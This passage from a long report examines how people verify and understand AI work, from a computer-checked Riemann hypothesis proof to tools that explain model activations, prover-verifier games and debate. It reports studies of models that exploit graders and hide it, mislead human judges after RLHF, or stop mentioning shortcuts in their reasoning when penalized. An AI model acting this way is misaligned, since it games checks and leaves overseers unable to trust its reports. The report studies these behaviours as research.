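But researchers can check only claims that somebody has stated. When they confirm five differences between men's and women's eyes, they do not learn which signs account for the rest of the network's accuracy. A hospital that wanted all of that accuracy would have to use the network.

Some claims also take far longer to check than others. Every retinal photograph came with a record of the patient's sex, so researchers could check predictions of sex at once. Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict which patients would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. Anyone who extracted a new warning sign from it would have to follow new patients for years to test it, or find old photographs of people whose later health is on record.

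There may have been little new knowledge to extract in that case. The network scored 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator, and combining the two still gave 0.72. The network may mostly have been detecting familiar risk factors, such as age, from the eye.

Findings about Alzheimer's are also hard to check because the diagnoses used to check them are uncertain. The 81 people in the original group and the 25 in the test group were diagnosed by different methods, so a formula's result could differ from a diagnosis and still be correct. In mathematics, by contrast, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, even one that nobody could read.

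## The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Anyone can download the whole proof, and computers have checked every step. But mathematicians are still working out why it works, and Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

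### What the hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann put forward the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which adds up the reciprocals of all the whole numbers after raising each to a power s:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, and Leonhard Euler used this fact to rewrite the sum as a product with one factor for each prime. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) illustrates this step. The function therefore carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have two parts and so correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points lie on one vertical line, where the real part (the first part of the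 number) is ½.

According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the hypothesis, if true, gives the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. There are 78,498 primes below 1 million, and the standard estimate is 78,628, which is 130 too high. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of 1 million. Alpöge also proved a generalized version, which gives similar control over narrower groups, such as the primes that end in 7.

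### What Lean does

A formal proof states every step, including the many that proofs in mathematics journals leave for readers to fill in. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

To prove that n² + n is always even, someone could first show that it equals n × (n + 1), and then that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The kernel would reject the proof if either step were missing. A user who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, but Lean lists the gap among the theorem's assumptions. Most users build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

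Lean code is easier to read than a neural network in that everything in it has a name and an exact definition. Olah compared a network's weights to a program whose variables have no known meaning. Those names and definitions have not been enough to make Alpöge's proof understandable, though.

### Four checks in a day

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, called modules, with a four-page note and no paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines, which would take 201 days to read at one line per second without a break. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* points out that two of the modules contain the whole claim. One defines what must be proved, and the other proves it by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185.

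People who use Lean set about checking it at once. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
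4. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

The criteria came from *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published on the Xena blog on November 12, 2026. OpenAI had already released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Buzzard argued that AI-written Lean code provides useful evidence only after somebody has run such tests.

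The first check depends on human judgment, because no computer can decide whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes a near miss with an early version of the statement. Lean assigns the zeta function a value at s = 1, where the function is undefined, and nobody had chosen that value deliberately. If it had been zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line, making the formal statement false whether or not the Riemann hypothesis is true. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1.

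The fourth check guards against faults in the checking software. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen one try this without instructions. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

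The results left little room for doubt. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the final theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no step was left unproved behind a "sorry," Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. One independent checker finished checking the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Confirming a theorem requires no new patients or photographs, so these checks are more conclusive than any rung of the ladder for medical claims.

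None of the checks shows why the hypothesis is true. Fukui, a psychiatrist who writes about proof, divides a journal referee's work into five parts: deciding whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the author claims, whether it matters, whether others can understand it, and who deserves credit. Lean does all of the first part and some of the second. Fukui calls the gap between proving a theorem and understanding it an "understanding debt." The Lean and Mathlib communities left the work of understanding the proof to others, writing that they looked forward to explanations of its new ideas.

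### How much of the length is necessary?

According to the note that came with the code, a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted three days later that this figure was a joke, and gives the real length as 60,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, that would still take about five years of full-time reading, but Alpöge added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end."

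Some of the code covers mathematics that people already understand. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the proof. The rest builds the tools for it, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. A number theorist who knows one of those theories can skip thousands of lines.

A long Lean proof does not mean that a theorem is beyond human understanding. Fukui notes that Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, written in September 2026, is more than 13 million lines long. Mathematicians have had a proof of the theorem since 1995, when two papers containing the argument filled one issue of a journal.

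About two hundred volunteers tried to shorten Alpöge's proof. Jay reports that one project looked for code that the final theorems never use and found that deleting it would save at most about 8 percent. The shortened version never compiled. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) later found in *Pruned or Rewritten?* that 94.8 percent of the definitions and theorems in the volunteers' version contribute to the final results. The proof contained little unused material, but it wasn't necessarily the shortest possible.

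On November 25, Luke Sernau, another researcher at Anthropic, released a much shorter proof written with colleagues and Claude. It came in two editions, one for readability and one for brevity.

| Version | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 175,187 | 17,374,215 |
| Volunteers' version | 47,885 | 14,583,569 |
| Sernau's readable edition | 801 | about 477,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition | 792 | about 113,000 |

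The compact edition is about 154 times shorter than the original. It compiles in one or two hours on an ordinary computer, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful rented machine. By November 26, the compact edition had passed the same kinds of checks with six different kernels, according to Rubinstein in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

Sernau's team rewrote the proof rather than trimming it. Takamatsu and colleagues compared the community's copy of the readable edition with the volunteers' longer version and found that only 47 of the copy's 26,018 definitions and theorems matched any in the longer version. The average definition or theorem was still about 13.6 lines long, so the readable edition was shorter because it needed far fewer of them. How much of this work Claude did is not public.

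A tool's transparency is a limit when it gives readers 17 million lines and an equally rigorous proof needs only 113,000. The shorter proof may still be far from the shortest possible, and it is also hard to read. Takamatsu and colleagues quote its accompanying notes, which state that "No mathematician has read it through."

### Accounts for human readers

On the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). He put a readable proof about frictionless fluids first, a readable but incomplete proof about ordinary fluids second, and the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the Riemann proof to stand but thought that distilling its ideas would take years.

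Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that experts could not make sense of the outline of the argument in Alpöge's note. One said, "It reads like it was written by an insane person," and took the proof seriously only because of the Lean code.

Other people began writing guides within hours. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated atlas that dates from the day of the release, condenses the argument to three sentences. In plainer terms, the steps are:

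1. A running total that depends on the primes stays under a certain ceiling throughout long stretches of numbers. At x, the ceiling is only slightly higher than the square root of x.
2. A zero to the right of the line would be incompatible with that ceiling, so there are none.
3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of the line, so there are none to the left either.

The stretches can start as late as anyone likes, and one that starts at 10,000 extends to 1 million. Almost all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling. The argument chains together about √x theta lifts, which are a known way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For x = 1 million, that is about 1,000 lifts. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain.

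The three sentences are short enough for anyone to remember, but they leave out how to prove the ceiling. Repeating the proof or using its method on another problem would be a fair test of understanding, and a mathematician who knew only these sentences could not do either.

Longer guides go further but do not close this gap. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write one that was 164 pages long on November 21 and 265 pages a day later. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a sum over primes and their powers, but reduces that bound to thirteen further claims that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), published on December 2, gives a short derivation that also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. Mathematicians can already explain briefly how the hypothesis follows from the bound.

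A map of the code can help a mathematician find the right module, but they still have to work out what the module does. The treemap, whose account of the checks dates from November 23, draws every module as a rectangle and lets readers highlight the steps in Alpöge's timeline. It locates those steps using a blueprint by the GitHub user jae-63, who searched the code for likely names and read parts of it. The treemap's notes describe this as "one reader's interpretation." The treemap also uses a program to guess each module's area of mathematics, but the guesses agree with a language model's reading only about half the time.

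Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a full proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It follows Sernau's shorter arrangement and draws only on published mathematics, without referring to the Lean code. The contents run past page 550, which helps correct estimates based on line counts. Jay had calculated that the compact edition might correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages, but used the ratio implied by Alpöge's joke. With the real figure of 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310, which now looks too low.

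Interest in the ideas is strong. Fukui describes three mathematicians' proposal for an open collaboration to produce a proof that people can read. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### What is a proof for?

Some philosophers doubt that a text nobody understands should count as a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proofs justify belief in a theorem because people can understand and share them. In principle, a mathematician can go through a proof and see that the theorem is true without trusting anyone. A person who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's kernel accepted 17 million lines has to trust the kernel and the people who ran it.

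Fukui summarizes a related argument that the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made in 1979. They held that mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. A formal derivation that nobody reads never goes through this process. They concluded that formal verification of programs could not play the role in computing that proofs play in mathematics.

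This argument has not held up well as an account of how people become certain. Anyone can rerun the kernel, and proofs read by people also require trust. The classification of finite simple groups, a major theorem of modern algebra, spans hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read all of it. The mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky found an error in one of his own important papers years after publishing it. Readers had trusted him and had not checked the difficult details.

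On the day Alpöge released his proof, another attempt at the Riemann hypothesis also showed that being readable doesn't make a proof correct. Torres reports that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. The draft was much easier to read than Alpöge's code, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months studying it. By the end of the day, Vakil had heard from several readers whose AI models had found problems in it.

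De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were closer to the truth about what mathematicians do with a proof. People still have to simplify, teach and use it, but they can now start after they know the theorem is true. Fukui argues that this work matters because methods spread only through people who understand them. Mathematicians can't apply the idea behind a long chain of theta lifts to the next problem if nobody understands why the chain works.

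Extracting a theorem from an AI is separate from extracting the method used to prove it. People can already use the theorem without Claude. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for prime numbers that is always correct if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. That guarantee now applies, and nobody has to understand Alpöge's proof to rely on it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the method is missing, but calling the whole result empty ignores what mathematicians can do with the theorem.

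### Too long or too hard?

Research on software gives some support to people who expect mathematicians to draw out the ideas from the proof. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) describes a doctoral thesis from the 1980s on what it means to understand a program. Letovsky built a system that looked for familiar patterns in a program and replaced each one with a short reference to a library, so that a programmer who knew the library would have less to read.

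Letovsky suggests that proofs may work similarly, becoming easier to understand as they get shorter relative to a library of ideas that readers already know, and as their authors name recurring patterns. Chess masters do something like this when they see several pieces as one chunk. Letovsky was writing about OpenAI's proofs, but Sernau's rewrite fits the idea quite well. Takamatsu and colleagues found that the rewrite separates a general library from the part specific to the Riemann hypothesis, whereas the main divisions of the volunteers' version all depend on one another.

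The shortest text isn't always the easiest to understand, however. Sernau's readable edition is more than four times as long as the compact one, because it has a clearer structure and many more notes for readers.

The range of mathematics involved may be a greater obstacle than the number of lines. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five formal proofs by sorting their files into 35 fields. The Riemann proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 percent of the links between its steps joined different fields. These figures are rough, because Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the files automatically by names in them. But Tao also noticed on a first look that the proof draws on large parts of modern number theory and geometry.

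Few individuals could follow an argument across so many fields, but a group of specialists might divide it up. Zador adds that mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof required a new type of mathematics. If it didn't, Claude's advantage came largely from combining knowledge people already had, rather than from concepts only machines have. That makes human comprehension less likely to be the limit, though one reader might still be unable to follow a long chain of familiar steps.

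The evidence so far points to a transparency limit. Fifteen days after the release, people had a text 154 times shorter and a written account of several hundred pages, and Alpöge expects most of the original length to prove unnecessary. Mathematicians have produced longer arguments than Liu's without AI, including one missing piece of the finite simple groups classification that took more than 1,200 pages. A comprehension limit would become more plausible if, after years of rewriting, the hard estimate stopped getting shorter and specialists who had studied it still could not apply the method elsewhere.

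The case provides less evidence about interpretability tools, because Claude produced the proof as output and nobody had to examine its activations to obtain it. Even if mathematicians understand every line of the code, they may not know how Claude arrived at a chain of √x theta lifts, or what else its weights contain about number theory.

### When the readable proof is not the checked one

Alpöge's release had no explanation that people could follow. A result that OpenAI announced in September 2026 had the opposite problem. It was a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and it shows that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. OpenAI supplied both a written proof and a Lean proof, so readers could reasonably assume that the computer had checked the written argument.

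Torres summarizes an October study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one. They warn that when an AI system translates a written argument into Lean, a successful check may provide no evidence that the written argument is right.

For example, suppose someone writes that n² + n is always even because n² and n are both even. The reason is wrong, since 3² and 3 are both odd, although their sum, 12, is even. An AI system translating this argument into Lean might instead prove the theorem by rewriting the sum as n × (n + 1). The kernel would accept the proof, and the theorem would be true, but anyone relying on the written version would learn the wrong reason.

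Because of the mismatch, the Lean check is no evidence against such a mistake in OpenAI's written proof, though the mismatch doesn't show that the proof contains one. In this report's terms, the written proof was not a faithful account of what the computer had verified. A reader could find the written proof clear and be certain of the theorem without reliable grounds for believing the explanation.

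Torres points out that Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof. Each new guide to the Riemann proof reintroduces it. The kernels accepted Sernau's code but did not check Liu's prose, which has to be judged separately. The illustrated atlas links every step in its summary to the corresponding Lean source, so readers who can read both can compare the explanation with the code.

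## AI systems that write explanations for people

AI systems helped write several of the guides to the Riemann proof, and they might also explain what other models have learned. In principle, a good AI explainer could ease both limits. It could examine millions of activations to find a short account that people had missed, and it could leave out whatever a particular reader already knows. This would bring L, the length of the account a reader gets, closer to L\*, the length of the shortest account that would work.

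### Labels for neurons

An early attempt on a large scale gave every neuron in a model a label. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and far smaller language model. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages of text along with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short label such as "words about rain."
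2. GPT-4 then sees only the label and some passages, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token.
3. The researchers score the label by the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a passage includes the words "take an umbrella today" and the neuron's real activations on them are 0, 0, 9 and 1. If the label leads GPT-4 to predict 0, 0, 8 and 3, the correlation is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. This test is forward simulation with GPT-4 in place of the human reader.

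Only about 1,000 neurons, or a third of 1 percent, got labels from GPT-4 that scored 0.8 or more. Labels by human contractors also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing was not the only problem.

Even a high score can mislead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes that the test can't distinguish a label for what a neuron does from a label for something that usually goes along with it, a limitation OpenAI's researchers acknowledged. If nearly every umbrella in the test passages appears on a wet day, "words about rain" will score well for a neuron that responds only to umbrellas, but the label will fail on a passage about umbrellas on a sunny beach.

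### From activations to sentences

Newer tools translate a model's activations directly into sentences without using labels. One is the activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers run the target model on some text, copy its activations, and insert them into the oracle's prompt next to a question in ordinary English. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know, such as what a hidden instruction told the target model to do.

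Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs neither questions nor known answers. It consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, reads the target model's activations at one token and writes a few short paragraphs describing them. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor succeed, using this measure:

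score = 1 − (error when rebuilding from the description ÷ error when always guessing the average)

If always guessing the average activations gives an error of 10, and rebuilding them from the description gives an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The tools for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the description to make sense to people, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude's summaries of the text that the target model had been processing. In early experiments without this step, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their scores rose.

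An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model began writing in it, so researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

In another experiment, researchers edited a description of a model's activations after the first line of a rhyming couplet. The description suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit." The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activations. The model then switched its rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured, though not completely, something that affected the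 model's writing.

The result closest to knowledge extraction comes from an auditing test. Researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to hide this. The model had learned about the flaws from documents describing a made-up Oxford study. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an AI auditor with the tool found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts, without seeing the training data. Auditors without the tool succeeded in less than 3 percent. Some of the tool's descriptions even named the Oxford study, although the text used to train the tool never mentioned it. The tool had drawn out something stored in the model's weights, but most attempts still failed, and the researchers already knew about the motive because they had trained the model to have it.

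### Details that the tools invent

The verbalizer also makes things up. In the rabbit example, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket," which isn't in the prompt. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. They advise reading for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

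With more training, the reconstruction score rose but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* suggests that this is because a description only has to identify the activations. For example, the verbalizer might write that the activations respond to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim, so the second, which is the actual explanation, could be false without lowering the score.

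*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out explanations that mislead people. For example, a verbalizer could always write "honest" where it should write "dishonest," and its reconstructor could learn to read the word that way. The activations would be rebuilt perfectly, but every human reader would be misled.

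Denamganaï also tested whether a reader can use the descriptions to tell true claims from false ones. An AI system wrote a short true account of each of 96 conversations with one open model and 93 with another. It then made false versions by changing one or two claims in each account. AI judges ranked the accounts after reading the tool's description of the activations.

Denamganaï scored the judges by how much they improved on their performance with shuffled descriptions, as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect ranking. Suppose a judge picks the true account 25 percent of the time when it reads a description from the wrong conversation, and 34 percent of the time when it reads the right one. It has gained 9 of the 75 points available, so its score is 12 percent.

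That was the gain for one model, and the gain for the other was about 25 percent. Judges who read the conversation itself gained 92 to 100 percent. Descriptions were much better at showing which conversation the activations came from, with gains of 58 to 74 percent for the first model. Replacing the description with an activation oracle's answer gave a gain of 19 percent on the close rivals. These were small open models, so tools for the largest models may do better.

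Anyone with the transcript can do without the tool in such cases. The tool would be most useful for describing what the transcript leaves out, so Denamganaï also gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran each question again without the hint to see whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether it had, but the tool's descriptions never mentioned the hint. By the test of three lengths, this is a transparency limit. The activations contained the information, and any reader could understand a short, faithful account such as "The hint changed the answer", but the tool didn't supply one.

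Success can also be misleading if the tool only repeats what the model read. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) gave a language model the original text without any activations. On some of the tasks used to evaluate these tools, the activations seemed to add nothing. The Oxford study is better evidence here because some descriptions named something the prompts didn't mention.

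*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that oracles' answers don't indicate how certain the oracle is, and quotes an earlier warning that one oracle "will frequently produce an answer even when confidence is low." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10 percent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. So if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, the concept may be missing from the activations, or the oracle may be unable to put it into words.

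### Training models to write checkable answers

Another approach changes how a model writes its answers so that people can check them without looking inside the model. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, after finding that a strong model's solutions to grade-school math problems became harder to check when they trained it only to get the right answer. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models.

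Their remedy was a game with three roles:

- The **helpful prover** earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **sneaky prover** earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **verifier**, a much smaller model, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

In each round of the game, the sneaky prover looks for errors that the verifier misses, and the verifier then trains on those errors to get better at catching them. The helpful prover has to write solutions that even a weak reader can distinguish from convincing but incorrect ones.

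The benefit extended to people, who became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as the models' training went on. However, they became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The game also trained the sneaky prover to write wrong solutions that fool people, so anyone who uses this method has to be sure which prover they are reading.

The version of the model whose solutions were easiest to check gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training for right answers alone. A developer could avoid this loss by keeping the more accurate model and having a second model rewrite its solutions for people. But a rewritten solution might reach the same answer by a different route, as happened with OpenAI's two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof.

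In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model's reward depends on people's approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way of training models to give answers that people like. The researchers gave people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem.

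The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks, although nobody had intended to train a misleading model. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models had learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the simple tests that people ran.

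Both studies rewarded models for convincing a reader, but only Kirchner and colleagues also based the reward on whether the answer was right. They could do this because every math problem came with a known answer. For knowledge that people don't yet have, there is often no known answer, and the only reward available may be the approval of someone who can't tell whether the model is right. The method could still help if models trained on problems with known answers also write checkable solutions to problems without them. The experiment didn't test this, because people could already solve the math problems it used.

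Later work has extended the idea from final answers to the reasoning that models write before answering. Denamganaï describes research by Anwar and colleagues showing that further training can make this reasoning more useful to someone trying to predict the model's behavior. How easily people can follow a model therefore depends partly on its developers' choices.

### A model that keeps track of its learner

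People can check a solution without learning to solve the next problem. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that models teach people. In agentic interpretability, a model talks with a person, estimates what they know, and uses that estimate to decide what to explain next. The model might simply remember that the person said they knew nothing about gravitational waves, or it might build a detailed map of what they understand and where they are confused.

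Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks that are slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. Their main example is an imagined AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with complex positional play, it would set puzzles at the edge of the player's ability, introduce a new concept in small steps and answer the player's questions.

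The grandmasters in the real chess study had no such help. When a grandmaster seemed not to learn a concept, a tutor could have tried more examples, then different ones. Continued failure after that would have been better evidence of a comprehension limit.

A tutor could also help the learner build up chunks over weeks of lessons, which no single document can do. The learner may then be able to follow an explanation that was too long for them at first.

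So far this is a proposal, and Kim and colleagues present their examples as hypothetical. It will be hard to test because the learner's replies shape the explanation. Two people who start with the same question may have different conversations, and if one learns more, the cause could be the method, the person or chance events in the discussion. A conversation also does not automatically produce anything that others can inspect. Kim and colleagues suggest having the model write a report at the end, which people could check and correct.

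### New words for machine concepts

An AI tutor may need to discuss a concept that has no name. Hewitt and colleagues argued in 2025 that existing words are not enough for understanding AI, and proposed adding new ones to a model's vocabulary. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a list for the new word and train only those numbers, using examples of answers that fit the concept. In their first demonstrations, one new word controlled the length of the model's answers and another made them more varied.

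The word could also stand for one of the model's own concepts. Kim and colleagues give the example of "machine good," meaning whatever the model counts as a good answer, which may differ slightly from what people mean by "good." A person could ask the model to make an answer more "machine good," or to explain why one answer is more "machine good" than another.

A follow-up study, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked models to define their new words. To test a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the word and checked whether it affected the answers in the same way. This is a better test than asking whether the definition sounds right.

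But some explanations that passed the test of faithfulness made no sense to people. After learning a word for very short answers, a model offered "lack" as a synonym, and asking for a "lack answer" did produce shorter answers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The synonym predicts and controls the model's behavior but doesn't tell a person why it works.

### What Kim and colleagues concede

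Agentic interpretability depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues accept that it may be the wrong tool if a model is deceiving people, and that a conversation may miss important behavior. They think methods that inspect a model's internals may work better for high-stakes safety work. They also argue that people should start learning from models while most are still cooperative.

One proposal is to use conversation even with a model that might be deceptive. Researchers could change the model's internals while asking it to explain what has changed, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers can see for themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers would need to understand that evidence well enough to notice a contradiction.

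Incomplete explanations are less of a problem for teaching than for safety. A chess player who learns three of AlphaZero's ideas benefits even if the tutor leaves out a hundred others, but someone checking a model for hidden dangers could miss one that the explanation omits.

### Moving the faithfulness problem to the explainer

The main objection to all of these methods is that they don't solve the faithfulness problem. People still have to ask whether the explanation matches the model, as they did with diagrams, and mistakes in the explainer's fluent prose are easier to believe because the prose is easier to read.

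*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares AI-written explanations with people's accounts of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers could tell that the reasons were false only because they had a separate record of the choice.

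Training can make an explainer less faithful even when its developers are trying to improve its behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning getting a good grade without properly doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. In a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

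If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning probably caused the drop in how often they were mentioned.

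The penalty had reached the reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in 2025. They penalized a model for openly planning to cheat, and it learned to hide its plans and kept cheating.

Neither model was teaching anyone, so these results apply to AI tutors only by analogy. But a developer who rewards a tutor for explanations that learners find clear and reassuring would be applying the same kind of pressure. The easiest way for the tutor to earn that reward may be to leave out whatever is confusing, even if it is true.

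### Testing an explanation by its predictions

Readers can test an explanation by using it to make a prediction and seeing whether the prediction comes true. This worked for the definitions of new words, for the rhyme that changed from "rabbit" to "mouse," and for the hint in the multiple-choice questions. In each case, the researchers compared the explanation with what the model did, so a fluent but false explanation could fail the test.

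The reply is strongest when the explanation is a claim about the world, such as the one about vessel branches in men's retinas, because people can check it without knowing whether the system described its own workings accurately. So a system that misdescribes its own workings can still be a good source of hypotheses, as long as somebody tests them.

Claims about what a model believes are much harder to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool to look for signs that Claude suspected it was being tested but didn't say so. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so they compared the tool's results under different conditions. They found more signs of suspicion in test scenarios than in real use, and tended to find fewer when they rewrote the scenarios to be more realistic.

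*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the tool was tracking something, but questions whether it was a belief. The activations might just represent how artificial a prompt looks. They would then also change when the prompts became more realistic, and the description "the model thinks this is a test" would make successful predictions even if the model had no such belief. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case where they predict different activations, such as an artificial-looking prompt that the model has good reason to think is real.

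Predictions can also be right for the wrong reason when the test cases are too familiar, as with the label about rain. A person must be able to work out what an explanation predicts. If the explanation is too complicated for that, a second AI system can make the predictions, but then the test shows only that the explanation is useful to an AI system.

### Paying a second model to find faults

A second model can also act as a critic. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Each system is rewarded for winning, so it has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The hope is that pointing out a flaw takes less effort and expertise than finding the answer.

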